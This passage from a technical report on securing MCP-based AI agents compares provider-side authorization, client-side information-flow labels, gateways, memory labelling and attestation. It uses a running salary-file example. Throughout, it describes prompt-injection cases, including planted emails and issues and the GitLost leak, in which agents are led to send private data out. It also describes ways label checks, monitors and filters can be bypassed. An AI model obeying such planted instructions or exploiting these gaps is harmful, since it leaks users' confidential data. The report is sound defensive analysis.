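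PAuth checks whether a call follows from the task but doesn't check who may read the data. Suppose the document service has a tool that returns the highest salary in the file, and Alice asks the agent to send that number to Mallory. The number arrives in a signed envelope and the recipient matches the task, so the mail service sends the message without a prompt. This breaks the rule that only Alice and Priya may learn the figures. Sharma and colleagues leave such rules to a separate access-control layer, which could run alongside PAuth.

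A more basic problem is that the salary file reaches the client before any of these checks on outgoing mail. A client controlled by malware could upload the file to Mallory's website, which would not check anything. Sharma and colleagues' assumptions reflect this limit, since they treat the agent as an attacker when discussing authorization but as honest when discussing privacy. PAuth therefore protects payments much better than secrets, because a thief has to get the money out through the bank, which can check the call, while a secret can leave by any route the client can reach.

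### What the servers learn

Servers also have to read the user's task. Sharma and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, since a server cannot check a call against a task it has not received. In their prototype, a relay sends the task to every connected server. If Alice had also connected a calendar and a recipe service, both would receive a task showing that she was sending Priya salary figures. A fully specified task reveals even more, because it contains the names, addresses and amounts that a looser request leaves out. MCP's principle that servers should not read the whole conversation favors sharing less.

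Checking a value can expose the data behind it. With OAuth, Chase would see only a payment of 300. With PAuth, it also receives Citi's signed balance of 1,200. Sharma and colleagues argue that a user who links two accounts in one task implicitly consents to this. That seems reasonable for one balance, but it is harder to accept for salaries. If Alice asked the agent to send Priya the average of nine salaries, the mail service would need all nine to check the arithmetic, even though the message contains only the average.

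Payment protocols avoid some of this by sharing less. Google announced AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and count every agent as a potential attacker. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user approves a signed permission that can limit the amount and the merchants. One example allows up to 200 dollars at a single shop. The payment carries a hash, a short fingerprint, of the checkout details that the merchant signed. The payment companies can use the hash to tie the payment to that purchase without needing a free-form task description. AP2 also lets the sender withhold certain fields, such as names on the list of permitted merchants. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* uses the same technique to share only the minimum that each party needs. These designs rely on a payment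 having a few fixed fields, which a salary summary does not have.

### Running and adopting PAuth

Every participating server needs a language model to translate tasks. In the tests, translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task, and each server's provider would pay this separately. That is cheap compared with a bank transfer, but perhaps not for a free service that handles millions of small requests.

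The servers also need each other's public keys to check signatures. In the prototype, they exchange keys through the relay, which PAuth treats as untrusted. A malicious relay could present its own key as Citi's and then sign false balances, so a real deployment would need another way to verify the keys. DStar avoids part of this problem by including the creator's public key in each category's name.

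Providers can adopt PAuth one at a time, but each protects only the calls it receives. If Alice's document service adopts PAuth and her mail service does not, the message to Mallory goes out unchecked. If only the mail service adopts it, it can still catch the wrong recipient, but figures from the document service arrive unsigned, so the mail service has to ask Alice about any message that depends on them. For a service that won't change its software, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation could run a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and does the checks on the service's behalf, though the guarantee would then depend on that proxy.

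## How can a provider supply the labels that a client enforces?

Under PAuth, each provider checks the calls it receives. A provider can instead tell the client who may read the data and who wrote it, and let the client do the checking. Both CaMeL and FIDES need this information, and a client usually can't work it out alone. When the document service returns the salary file, Alice's client receives the text and perhaps a file name, but the list of people who may open the file is in the service's database.

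A client can't reliably guess labels from context. For example, a public GitHub repository can contain a draft release that only people with write access can see. A client that assumed everything in a public repository was public would mislabel the draft, but GitHub has the access information to label it correctly.

### Labels inside MCP messages

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that Microsoft and GitHub built in 2026, in which MCP servers send labels to clients. MCP messages have an optional metadata field called `_meta`, where developers can put information that the protocol doesn't define. The prototype puts labels and policies there, so clients that don't support them can still use the same servers.

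1. The client asks a server for its list of tools. The server can attach a policy to each tool, either as a short program in a policy language called Rego or as the name of a well-known policy.
2. The client calls a tool, and the server returns the result with a label. The label can cover the whole result or particular fields.
3. The client combines this label with the label of the conversation, much as FIDES does.
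4. When the model proposes another call, the client attaches the current labels to it. The text of a message can have a different label from the call as a whole.
5. A policy engine applies the tool's policy to the labelled call. The outcome is "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" means that the user decides.
6. If the call goes ahead, a server that supports labels can use those on the arguments to label its own result.

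In Alice's case, the document service would label the salary file as readable by Alice and Priya. The mail service would label each email with its sender and recipients, and publish a policy for its "send" tool. The two companies would not have to communicate, because the client would check the labels against the policy.

Because the client attaches the labels to the call, the mail service would learn that only Alice and Priya may read the text. Unlike under PAuth, it would not receive Alice's whole task. The service could also check the label, but it could not tell whether the client had attached the right one.

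### A policy for posting to a channel

Microsoft's example policy governs a tool that posts messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service. Before deciding, the policy engine calls another tool on the same server to look up the channel's members. It then computes

missing = members(channel) \ readers(message),

which is the set of people who would see the message but may not read its contents.

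| Conversation | People missing from the reader set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Any number | Allow |
| Untrusted | None | Allow |
| Untrusted | At least one | Ask the user, and identify them |

Suppose Alice's agent tries to post the salary summary in a channel whose members are Alice, Priya and Ben, but only Alice and Priya are permitted to read the summary. If the planning model has read the stranger's email, the client prompts Alice for approval before posting and identifies Ben in the prompt. If the model has read only trusted material, the client posts the summary without prompting her, and Ben learns the figures.

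Like the looser policy that Costa and colleagues tested, this policy stops an attacker from triggering a release, but it doesn't protect Alice if she chooses the wrong channel or forgets that Ben is in it. To guard against these mistakes, a provider could remove the condition that allows every call from a trusted conversation.

The subtraction works only if both services identify people the same way. Microsoft's example compares user IDs from its own products. Alice's document service might identify Priya by an account number, and her mail service by an email address. If the client couldn't match the two, it would count Priya as missing and ask Alice about a message that Priya is allowed to read.

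### What GitHub labels as private or untrusted

GitHub's MCP server adds labels to its results if the client's configuration enables them. Each result gets one confidentiality label, "public" or "private", and one integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label depends on who can see the data, and the integrity label on who could have written it.

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Reason |
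|---|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Public | Untrusted | Outsiders can propose changes that end up in the file |
| File in a private repository | Private | Trusted | Only collaborators can add content |
| Issue in a private repository | Private | Untrusted | An attacker may control the text of an issue |
| Draft release in a public repository | Private | Trusted | Only people with write access can create or see it |
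| List of a public repository's collaborators | Private | Trusted | GitHub maintains the list and restricts who can see it |
| Security alert | Private | Untrusted | It can quote code that an attacker wrote |

Microsoft describes issues from private repositories as trusted, but GitHub's label package marks all issue text as untrusted. The package's choice is safer, because a company may copy customers' complaints into its private issues. Similarly, if a collaborator pastes a stranger's email into a private file, the text will be labeled "trusted" although the stranger wrote it.

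Because the "private" label doesn't list who may read the data, the client has to look up the repository's readers through GitHub's API just before it sends something. This keeps the reader list current, but the client must record which repository the data came from. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a repository that Alice shares with Priya from one she shares with Ben.

#### One label for a mixed result

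When a search returns issues from both public and private repositories, GitHub labels the whole result private, even if only one of 20 issues comes from a private repository. The result enters the agent's context as a single block, and the model could copy any part of it into a later message. If each issue had its own label, the client might treat a public issue as safe to publish even after the model had read it alongside the private one.

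Separate labels for the fields in a result would help a client that can split the result before the model reads it. FIDES can split a result by putting some fields in variables, so a single label for the whole result is less useful to it.

GitHub labels an empty search result public because it contains no repository data, but an empty result can still reveal something. If the agent searches Alice's private repositories for the name of a possible merger partner and finds nothing, anyone told the result learns that no file there mentions the company. The leak is small, but many searches could reveal more.

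GitHub's server doesn't enforce these labels. According to the label package's documentation, *ifc* (2026), the package only defines the labels, and the enforcement engine "lives in a separate service". A client that ignores the labels therefore gets the same data as before and can send it anywhere.

### What the available clients enforce

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for labels, which users turn on with the `FIDES_IFC` setting. It updates the conversation's label after every tool result and applies built-in policies to some of GitHub's own tools. Microsoft acknowledges that it doesn't yet cover the rest of GitHub's tools or any other MCP server. It can stop private code from reaching a public repository through the tools it covers, but it would not check a message that Alice's agent sent through another company's mail tool.

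Microsoft Agent Framework is a toolkit for developers who build their own agents. In June 2026, Microsoft described its version of FIDES as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". The developer's code attaches the labels, often using information from the provider. For example, a function that reads a GitHub issue can check whether the repository is public and label the text accordingly. For each tool that sends data out, the developer can set the highest confidentiality level the tool accepts and whether it may run after the agent has read untrusted text.

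In Microsoft's example, a planted issue contains instructions for an agent to read a file of credentials and post it as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but then treats the conversation as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework either blocks the comment or asks the user. Developers can run the system without blocking anything to find out how much ordinary work blocking would interrupt.

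The framework has three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and credentials. These levels are less expressive than reader sets. If Alice's mail tool accepts private data, the salary summary can go to either Priya or Mallory, and if it accepts only public data, the summary can go to neither. The trust setting can block mail after the agent has read a planted email, but it doesn't check the recipient.

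A developer may also forget to label a tool. By default, the framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public, and Microsoft says that such a tool therefore "fails closed". This is true for trust, because the framework then blocks tools that refuse untrusted text, but not for confidentiality. If the developer forgets to label the salary file, the framework treats it as public and lets a tool that has only a confidentiality limit send it out.

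### Gateways for services without labels

Most services don't supply labels, so developers have tried adding them at a gateway, a relay between the client and its tools. Microsoft has released such a gateway with its prototype. For each tool, somebody has to describe the format of the results, write a function that labels them and choose a policy. That person needs to know how the service controls access, which the provider understands best.

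As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests using the tool hints that MCP already supports. A gateway could allow any read-only tool that stays within a closed system. If a read-only tool reaches the outside world, as web search does, the gateway could allow only public arguments, because search terms can carry secrets. It could label results from such tools as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. These rules are easy to set up, but they can't produce the reader set {Alice, Priya}.

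#### SAMOS: a label for each tool

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a gateway called SAMOS that labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, each "high" or "low", one for the confidentiality of what the tool reads and one for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. The gateway also gives the whole session a level, which starts at low and changes as the agent uses tools.

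Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub leak of May 2025. After the agent lists the public repository's issues, the session's level is low. SAMOS therefore blocks the agent from reading a private repository, whose level is high, so the private data never reaches the model.

Ntousakis evaluated SAMOS only with this case study, and did not run a benchmark or measure how much legitimate work it would block. The rule in the example would also stop an agent that needed a private file to answer a public bug report, even if it planned to send the answer only to a colleague.

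SAMOS also can't assign a single label to a tool that handles both public and private data, such as GitHub's file-reading tool. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the confidentiality of each file, or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. If the tool reports on each file, SAMOS again depends on the provider to label data. If the tool is split, the planning model has to choose the right one, and the public tool must refuse private files. Splitting a tool would not solve Alice's problem, because the confidentiality of a sent email depends on its recipient, and Alice can write to anyone.

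#### GitHub Agentic Workflows: guards and a monitor

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an AI agent do routine work on a repository, such as sorting new issues. The agent runs in a sealed-off container with restricted internet access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the MCP gateway runs in a separate, trusted container and starts the MCP servers itself. A hijacked agent therefore can't simply ignore the gateway.

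The gateway divides the work between two components. A guard written for a particular service inspects each call and result, and labels the data with tags. A monitor then compares the tags without knowing what they mean. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the rules. The agent may read an item if

secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent) and integrity(item) ⊇ required integrity(agent),

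and it may write to a destination if

secrecy(agent) ⊆ secrecy(destination) and integrity(destination) ⊆ integrity(agent).

Suppose a private repository has the secrecy tag "project-x". An agent needs that tag to read the repository. A public comment thread doesn't have the tag, so an agent that has it can't write there. This resembles the clearances that Denning described, and the gateway controls both reads and writes. To add another service, such as the project tracker Jira, developers would write a new guard and leave the monitor unchanged.

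The guard gives each item on GitHub an integrity level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged code ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors, then everything else. The gateway removes items below the workflow's minimum before the model reads them. By default, GitHub sets the minimum at collaborator level for public repositories and sets none for private ones. Maintainers can raise an issue's level by adding a label to it.

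This filter would remove a stranger's planted issue from a workflow that uses the public default, whereas FIDES can keep the issue in a variable. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them, so its maintainers must lower the minimum, which also lets planted text reach the model. GitHub Next points out that the filter also fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

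#### Does GitHub enforce secrecy yet?

In mid-2026, GitHub Next wrote that the system tracked secrecy but did not control it, meaning that the gateway labelled private data but didn't stop the agent from posting it in public. GitLost, an attack named by the security firm Noma Security, exploited a setup of this kind. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow could read an organisation's private repositories and post public comments, so a planted issue could make the agent post private data in a comment. In July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no fix in code.

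The gateway's documentation, GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), helps explain the gap. In April, the gateway could already restrict a destination to data from named repositories. But for a workflow that covered all repositories, the matching setting let the destination accept everything, and GitHub's default covers every repository that the token can reach.

GitHub had probably begun to enforce secrecy by 12 July, when it merged *feat* (2026). This code change lets a workflow opt out of protections against moving private data into public places. An opt-out makes sense only if the protections are on by default, but this evidence is indirect because the change itself adds only the exceptions. Developers can switch off the protections for the whole workflow or exempt particular servers, though a stricter mode forbids the complete opt-out.

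The gateway has much less information about other companies' services than about GitHub's. Under a change GitHub merged in March, it treats every MCP server other than GitHub's as a destination for data and filters only what comes from GitHub. If Alice connected her document service, the salary file would arrive without a label until somebody wrote a guard for that service.

### Can the client rely on a label?

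Anyone can run an MCP server, and a dishonest operator can attach false labels. This problem has shaped MCP's existing annotations, which describe whether a tool only reads data, can destroy something, can safely run twice or reaches the outside world. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint that clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server.

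A false label is more dangerous in some places than in others.

| False claim | Made by | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| "This salary file is public" | The document service | The figures can leave through any tool, but the service already had the file and could have published it |
| "This text is trusted" | A weather server that has planted instructions | The agent may follow the instructions and use Alice's other services |
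| "This tool may receive private data" | A malicious note-taking server | The agent may send it the salary figures |

Alice already relies on the document service to keep the file secret, so her client loses little by accepting its confidentiality labels. A false trust label from the weather server, however, gives that server influence over data it never held. Policies written by servers carry the same risk. In Microsoft's prototype, a server can publish the policy for its own tools, so a malicious server could allow everything. Alice's client, or her employer, should therefore decide which servers may label text as trusted or set their own policies.

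A dishonest server could also remove a restriction. If the agent sends the salary summary to a translation tool, the tool could return the translated text with the label "public". The client can prevent this by assuming that the result may contain anything it sent to the tool, and applying the input's restrictions to the result. Microsoft suggests this rule for tools that don't supply labels, and it would be just as useful for untrusted tools that do.

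MCP's metadata field lets developers try out labels before everyone agrees on a standard, but a client will ignore any label it doesn't recognise. Model Context Protocol notes that this approach suits an organisation that runs both the server and the client. In Alice's case, her two providers and the maker of her client would have to support the same labels.

### The proposal for a common standard

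Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed such a standard in SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, a formal proposal to change the Model Context Protocol. Morrow's summary, quoted on the discussion page for *SEP-1862*, describes labels on both requests and results. The labels could mark data as sensitive or private, warn of malicious activity and record where the data came from. The proposal includes rules for carrying the labels through a session, and lets a server label each item in a mixed search result separately.

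Morrow's related proposal, SEP-1862, would let a client query a server about a particular call before making it. For example, a client could check whether a call to GitHub's file-reading tool would open a private file. This would help with the tools that SAMOS cannot label in advance.

SEP-1913 would give clients a common vocabulary, but its markers for sensitive and private data don't list who may read it. A client could learn that the salary file is private without learning that Priya may read it. The client would still need something like the reader lists in Microsoft's prototype to let the summary go to her but not to Mallory.

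A group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies is reviewing the proposals. It can make recommendations but can't change the specification. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed SEP-1913 as a draft, and the group had not yet decided whether tool results should carry annotations at all.

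## Which failures does each layer catch, and where do they repeat each other?

Without a common standard for labels, Alice relies on two layers of protection. Her providers apply permissions, which here include scopes, recipient limits and any other rule about the calls they receive. Her client tracks information flows using whatever labels it has.

| Failure | Layer that can stop the leak | What that layer must know | What the other layer adds |
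|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email misleads the model, but the client works as designed | Client | Who may read the data, who would receive it, whose text led to the call | A narrow grant keeps other files out of reach |
| Malware controls the client | Provider, for anything outside the grant | What the user's task needs | Nothing |
| A thief uses a stolen token elsewhere | Provider | Which cryptographic key belongs to the client | Nothing |
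| The client runs no tracking | Provider, with coarse limits | The recipient, or the files the task needs | Nothing |
| A label is missing or false | Provider, if one of its limits covers the call | The recipient or the action, but no label | Cautious defaults in the client catch some cases |
| Saved data returns in a later session | Client | The data's earlier label | The service's sharing list can replace a lost reader set |
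| A document's sharing settings widen after the agent writes to it | Provider that stores the document | Who was allowed to read the text originally | The client has to supply that list |
| Data leaks within one provider | Client, or the provider with a coarser rule | The labels, or which calls belong to one session | The provider's rule also covers clients without tracking |
| Data leaks between two providers | Client | The source's labels and the recipients at the sink | Each provider can limit its own end |

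### A misled model, a hijacked client and a stolen token

A client that tracks flows can block the message to Mallory, whatever a planted email makes the model propose. A narrow grant can prevent a kind of leak that labels can't. An agent can reveal a fact about a file through its choice of calls, as with the recruiter's leaflet, and FIDES doesn't detect this. But if the token doesn't cover the file and the agent has no other copy, the file's contents can't influence any call.

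Malware that controls the client can skip the label checks, so only the grant limits it. If the grant covers only the salary file, the malware can't use it to get Alice's other documents, but nothing protects the salary figures.

OAuth tokens are typically bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A thief with a stolen token therefore doesn't need Alice's client. A provider can instead tie the token to a cryptographic key that the client keeps, which makes the token useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key. This doesn't help against malware inside the client, which can use the key there. It also made no difference in Hagverdiyev's experiment, because the misled model was working through the client that held the key.

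The organisation running the agent can also make theft harder by keeping tokens away from the model and from any code the agent runs. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a product from their own company, Corvic AI. The agent's code names a connection, such as GitHub, and separate software adds the credential only to requests addressed to that service. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The code could call GitHub, but it couldn't find the credential in its environment or in the file locations tested, and the credential didn't reach other websites.

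That is a small test of a company's own product, and Kenney and colleagues scored each threat out of 25 using their own judgement. The score for sending a credential to the wrong website fell from 20 to 4. The score for excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can still delete files with a hidden token if the token allows it.

### Clients without tracking and data without labels

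Clients can ignore labels such as Microsoft's, so a server can't assume that anyone will act on them. If a client doesn't track information flow, Alice's providers can guard against leaks through it only with measures they can apply alone, such as smaller grants and recipient limits.

Whoever runs the agent can add network controls, such as a sandbox that connects only to approved services. Model Context Protocol's post on tool annotations notes that developers of autonomous agents tend to prefer sandboxing to confirmation prompts. A sandbox could stop an upload to Mallory's website. But Tallam and Miller observe that if the sandbox allows mail, a planted instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible email.

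Tracking also fails when data has no label. In their MCPHunt tests, Li and colleagues added a guard that tracked the fake credentials and blocked unsafe writes. No credentials got through in eight of the nine risk categories. In the ninth, copying from a browser to local files, the leak rate was still 46.2%, and the guard had not registered some web responses as a source of sensitive data. The test used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers have withdrawn their earlier claim that the result held across models.

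A provider's limit can catch some of what these gaps let through. Suppose the document service fails to label the salary file, and Alice's client treats it as public. A mail service that lets the agent write only to Alice's colleagues will still block the message to Mallory. But it will let the same message through to Ben, a colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures.

### Data that outlives the session

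Suppose the agent saves the salary summary as a note on Monday, and on Thursday a new session uses the note in a staffing report. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a similar test case. An attacker gets an agent to store a confidential revenue forecast in its memory. Three days later, the user makes an ordinary request for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it.

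According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases labels at the end of each run, so it would not carry Monday's label over to Thursday. Newer designs keep labels between runs. *SPA* (2026) stores a value, its label and a description for the planning model separately, and restores the label when a later request uses the value. *MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry and protects it cryptographically, because anyone able to edit the memory could otherwise change the label. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each entry, because giving a whole session the strictest label of anything in it would make most of the memory unusable.

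There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Current benchmarks clear an agent's memory between tasks, as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out, so they can't detect a leak from one session to the next.

These designs manage the agent's own memory. If the agent saves the note with another company, that company's sharing list can do part of the same job. The client allows the save only if

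readers(note) ⊆ readers(summary).

On Thursday, the client can use the note's sharing list as its reader set. If nobody has been added to the list, it contains nobody the original label excluded. The service's ordinary access control has then preserved the confidentiality label, even if the service doesn't track information flow.

The integrity label has no such substitute. If the summary includes planted text from the stranger's email, a client that trusts Alice's private notes would also trust that text on Thursday. Later checks might not correct this, since *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that current defences typically check memory entries only when the agent writes them.

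#### When the sharing list changes

On Tuesday, Alice shares her whole notes folder with Ben. The client's check on Monday was correct, and the agent makes no call on Tuesday that it could check. Microsoft's Teams policy has the same limit, because it looks up a channel's members only when the agent is about to post. Protecting the summary requires, at every later time *t*,

readersₜ(note) ⊆ readers(summary).

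Only the service that stores the note can enforce this, because it handles the change in sharing. The client would have to send the summary's reader set along with the text. The service could then store that set as an upper limit on who may read the note and warn Alice before giving Ben access. Microsoft's prototype already sends labels with calls, so a service could build on that.

Copies also make usage limits harder to enforce. Kelbert and Pretschner's *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* gives the example of a rule that "not more than three employees may ever read this document". Enforcing it requires information about reads in every system that holds a copy. Similarly, if Priya copies Alice's note into another service, the note's limit doesn't apply to the copy unless that service also receives the limit.

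### Leaks within one provider and between two

A provider that handles both halves of a leak is better informed, but often not well enough. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his outstanding email. A colleague has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. The agent might helpfully answer Marco, without any attack. A client that tracks flows computes the reply's readers as

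{Alex, colleague} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it doesn't send the reply to Marco on its own.

The mail service holds both emails and would deliver the reply. A recipient limit wouldn't block it, because Marco is a legitimate correspondent. The service could refuse any message to Marco after the agent has read the sales preview, but under such a rule, an agent that reads the whole inbox could reply to almost no one. A coarse rule works better when users rarely need the combination it forbids, as with GitHub's public and private repositories. Such a rule also protects users whose clients have no tracking.

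When an agent reads data from one provider and writes it to another, only the client handles both the read and the write. Each provider can still restrict access to its own tools, but those restrictions stop helping once Alice has good reason to let the agent both read the salary file and write to Mallory.

### Which repetition is worth keeping?

Suppose both the mail service and the client limit recipients. If malware takes over the client, the mail service's limit still works. If the mail service's list is out of date, the client may still catch the mistake.

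The second check helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. If each lets through 5 of every 100 forbidden messages (an invented number) and their errors are unrelated, only about 1 in 400 gets past both. If the client copied its list from the mail service, 5 in 100 still get through. An outdated entry on that list, like the expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list, would let messages past both checks.

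The second check also blocks legitimate mail. If each check wrongly stops 4 of every 100 permitted messages, and their errors are unrelated, together they stop nearly 8. Somebody also has to update two lists. If Alice starts working with a new auditor and adds the address to only one list, the other check blocks her message. Two checks make sense when they use different information, such as a company's approved domains at the mail service and reader sets in the client.

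Denying a write tool twice is easier to justify. If Alice's agent only needs to read documents, her token can omit the write scope and her client can also block the tool. Neither rule needs a list of people or produces a prompt. The token's limit still holds if malware controls the client. MCP lets a client request missing scopes while it runs, so the token could later gain the write scope, but the client's rule would still block the tool.

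Asking Alice twice about the same message is the least useful repetition. If she approves it in the client without reading it, she will probably do the same when the mail service asks. Microsoft warns that routine approval "erodes vigilance", and Tallam and Miller suggest reserving prompts for riskier actions. The client is better placed to ask about flows, because it can tell her that Ben isn't allowed to read the text. For a few serious actions, such as a large payment, the provider should ask, because malware in the client could skip the client's prompt.

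Repeated rules also take work to maintain. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of APIs to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody can audit centrally. They recommend shared modules for common rules, such as "share only within domain". But if the provider and the client use the same module, a mistake in it weakens both layers.

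### Does either layer make the other redundant?

Sharma and colleagues call authorization and flow control "orthogonal". They say CaMeL and FIDES enforce limits that apply to every task, while authorization determines what an agent may do for one particular task. The two layers do serve different purposes, but they are less separate in practice. Both can block the same message to Mallory, and protecting a stored note requires the client to pass a reader set to the provider. PAuth's own signed envelopes also record how a value was produced, which is a limited form of flow tracking.

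The MCP maintainers instead distinguish hints from contracts. If a label is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from "the authorization layer, the transport, or the runtime". This is a good argument against relying on labels that no client enforces, but not against client-side tracking, because a client that checks labels before every call is part of the runtime.

Narrow scopes are useful even when a trusted client refuses bad calls, because a thief can steal the client's token, and an honest client can allow a bad call when a label is missing. Narrow scopes also make tracking more practical. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label, and recommends flow control in addition to least-privilege access, not in place of it. If Alice's token doesn't cover the hiring plan, the agent can't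 mix the plan into the summary by mistake, so Priya remains an allowed reader. Very fine scopes are harder to justify. If the client is well maintained and the files are only mildly sensitive, a separate consent screen for each file may not be worth the trouble.

Alice can choose a client she trusts, so tracking can protect her even though it gives her document provider no guarantee. Tracking is worthless if malware controls the client, but a planted email lets an attacker influence the model, not the software that checks its calls. Planted text was enough to cause the GitHub leak of 2025.

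### Could a provider demand proof that the client enforces flows?

The document service could refuse to release the salary file until the client proves that it enforces reader sets. Researchers in distributed usage control have studied this situation since the 2000s. They distinguish conditions that a provider can check before releasing data from obligations that apply afterwards, such as "do not pass this on" or "delete this within 30 days". A provider can ensure that the recipient meets an obligation only if the recipient's system contains an enforcement mechanism that the provider trusts. Otherwise, the provider can look for violations and penalise them, or rely on a promise.

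#### Proof of identity

*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a way for an installed copy of a client to prove that it is genuine. In October 2026 this extension had working group consensus but was still a draft.

1. The client creates a cryptographic key pair and sends the public key to an attester, usually the client maker's own server. It can add evidence about its software and hardware.
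2. The attester checks the client under its own policy and signs a statement tied to that key.
3. The client presents the statement to the authorization server and proves that it holds the matching private key. It can do the same with a resource server.

This helps against theft because the authorization server must tie refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens, to the client's key. But a genuine client still passes the check after its model has read a planted email.

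The signed statement can include other claims, so an attester could add "enforces reader sets". Looker and colleagues caution that such claims are only the attester's assertions, and their standard doesn't cover the evidence behind them. A client without a backend server may act as its own attester, so the document provider would be relying on the client maker's word. That may be enough if the maker is a large company bound by a contract, but an unknown developer could make the same claim.

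#### Proof of the running code

Stronger evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that can sign a statement about the code inside it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that another party can check that statement before sending sensitive data.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this technique in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's responses had passed through a particular safety filter. A public program containing the filter runs in the protected area and handles the private agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The hardware signs a hash of the program, together with a hash of the input and response. Anyone can check the program's hash against the published code.

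The check detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the code, the signed statement or the response. Generating responses and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one. The proof shows only that the filter ran, as Jin and colleagues stress, and one of their filters caught just 54% of unsafe content.

A FIDES-style label checker could replace the filter, but the design would need changes to protect a salary file. Jin and colleagues assume that the agent's developer may see inputs and responses, whereas the salary summary would have to stay encrypted until it reached an allowed recipient. They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter. The hash can cover the checker's policy, but the document provider would still have to decide whether that policy is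 strict enough. The hash also can't guarantee that labels arriving later from other services are correct.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that covers more of the agent. Omega's signed identity includes the agent's code, its model and the other components it depends on. Separate software checks each tool call against a policy and keeps a tamper-evident log. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed validation. But a language model that has passed validation can still act differently after reading a planted email, so the guarantee depends on the policy checks outside the agent. Omega also needs specialised server processors and graphics chips, so it suits a cloud service better than a client on Alice's laptop.

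#### Proof of behaviour

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that attestation should cover an agent's capabilities as well as the hardware it runs on. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a system that monitors what agents do on shared research computers. It gives each agent a profile of permitted files, network destinations, tools and data volumes, then watches the agent's requests to the operating system. If an agent goes outside its profile, AEGIS can slow it down, suspend it or end the job.

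AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in its tests, typically in under a second, with no false alarms on the legitimate tasks tried. The profiles alone caught 75%, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. Even a fast response may come too late to protect a short file such as Alice's. A profile that lists permitted destinations also wouldn't detect a message sent to Mallory through an approved mail service, so AEGIS would need reader sets to enforce Alice's rule.

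AEGIS also assumes that the defender controls the machines the agents run on. Alice's employer could meet that condition for agents on its own servers, but the document provider can't control her laptop. The provider could still look for violations, for instance by hiding a different marker in each client's copy of the file. If a marked copy turned up in public, the provider could block the client that received it. The risk of being blocked would give client makers a reason to be careful, but the markers work only after a leak and only on verbatim copies.
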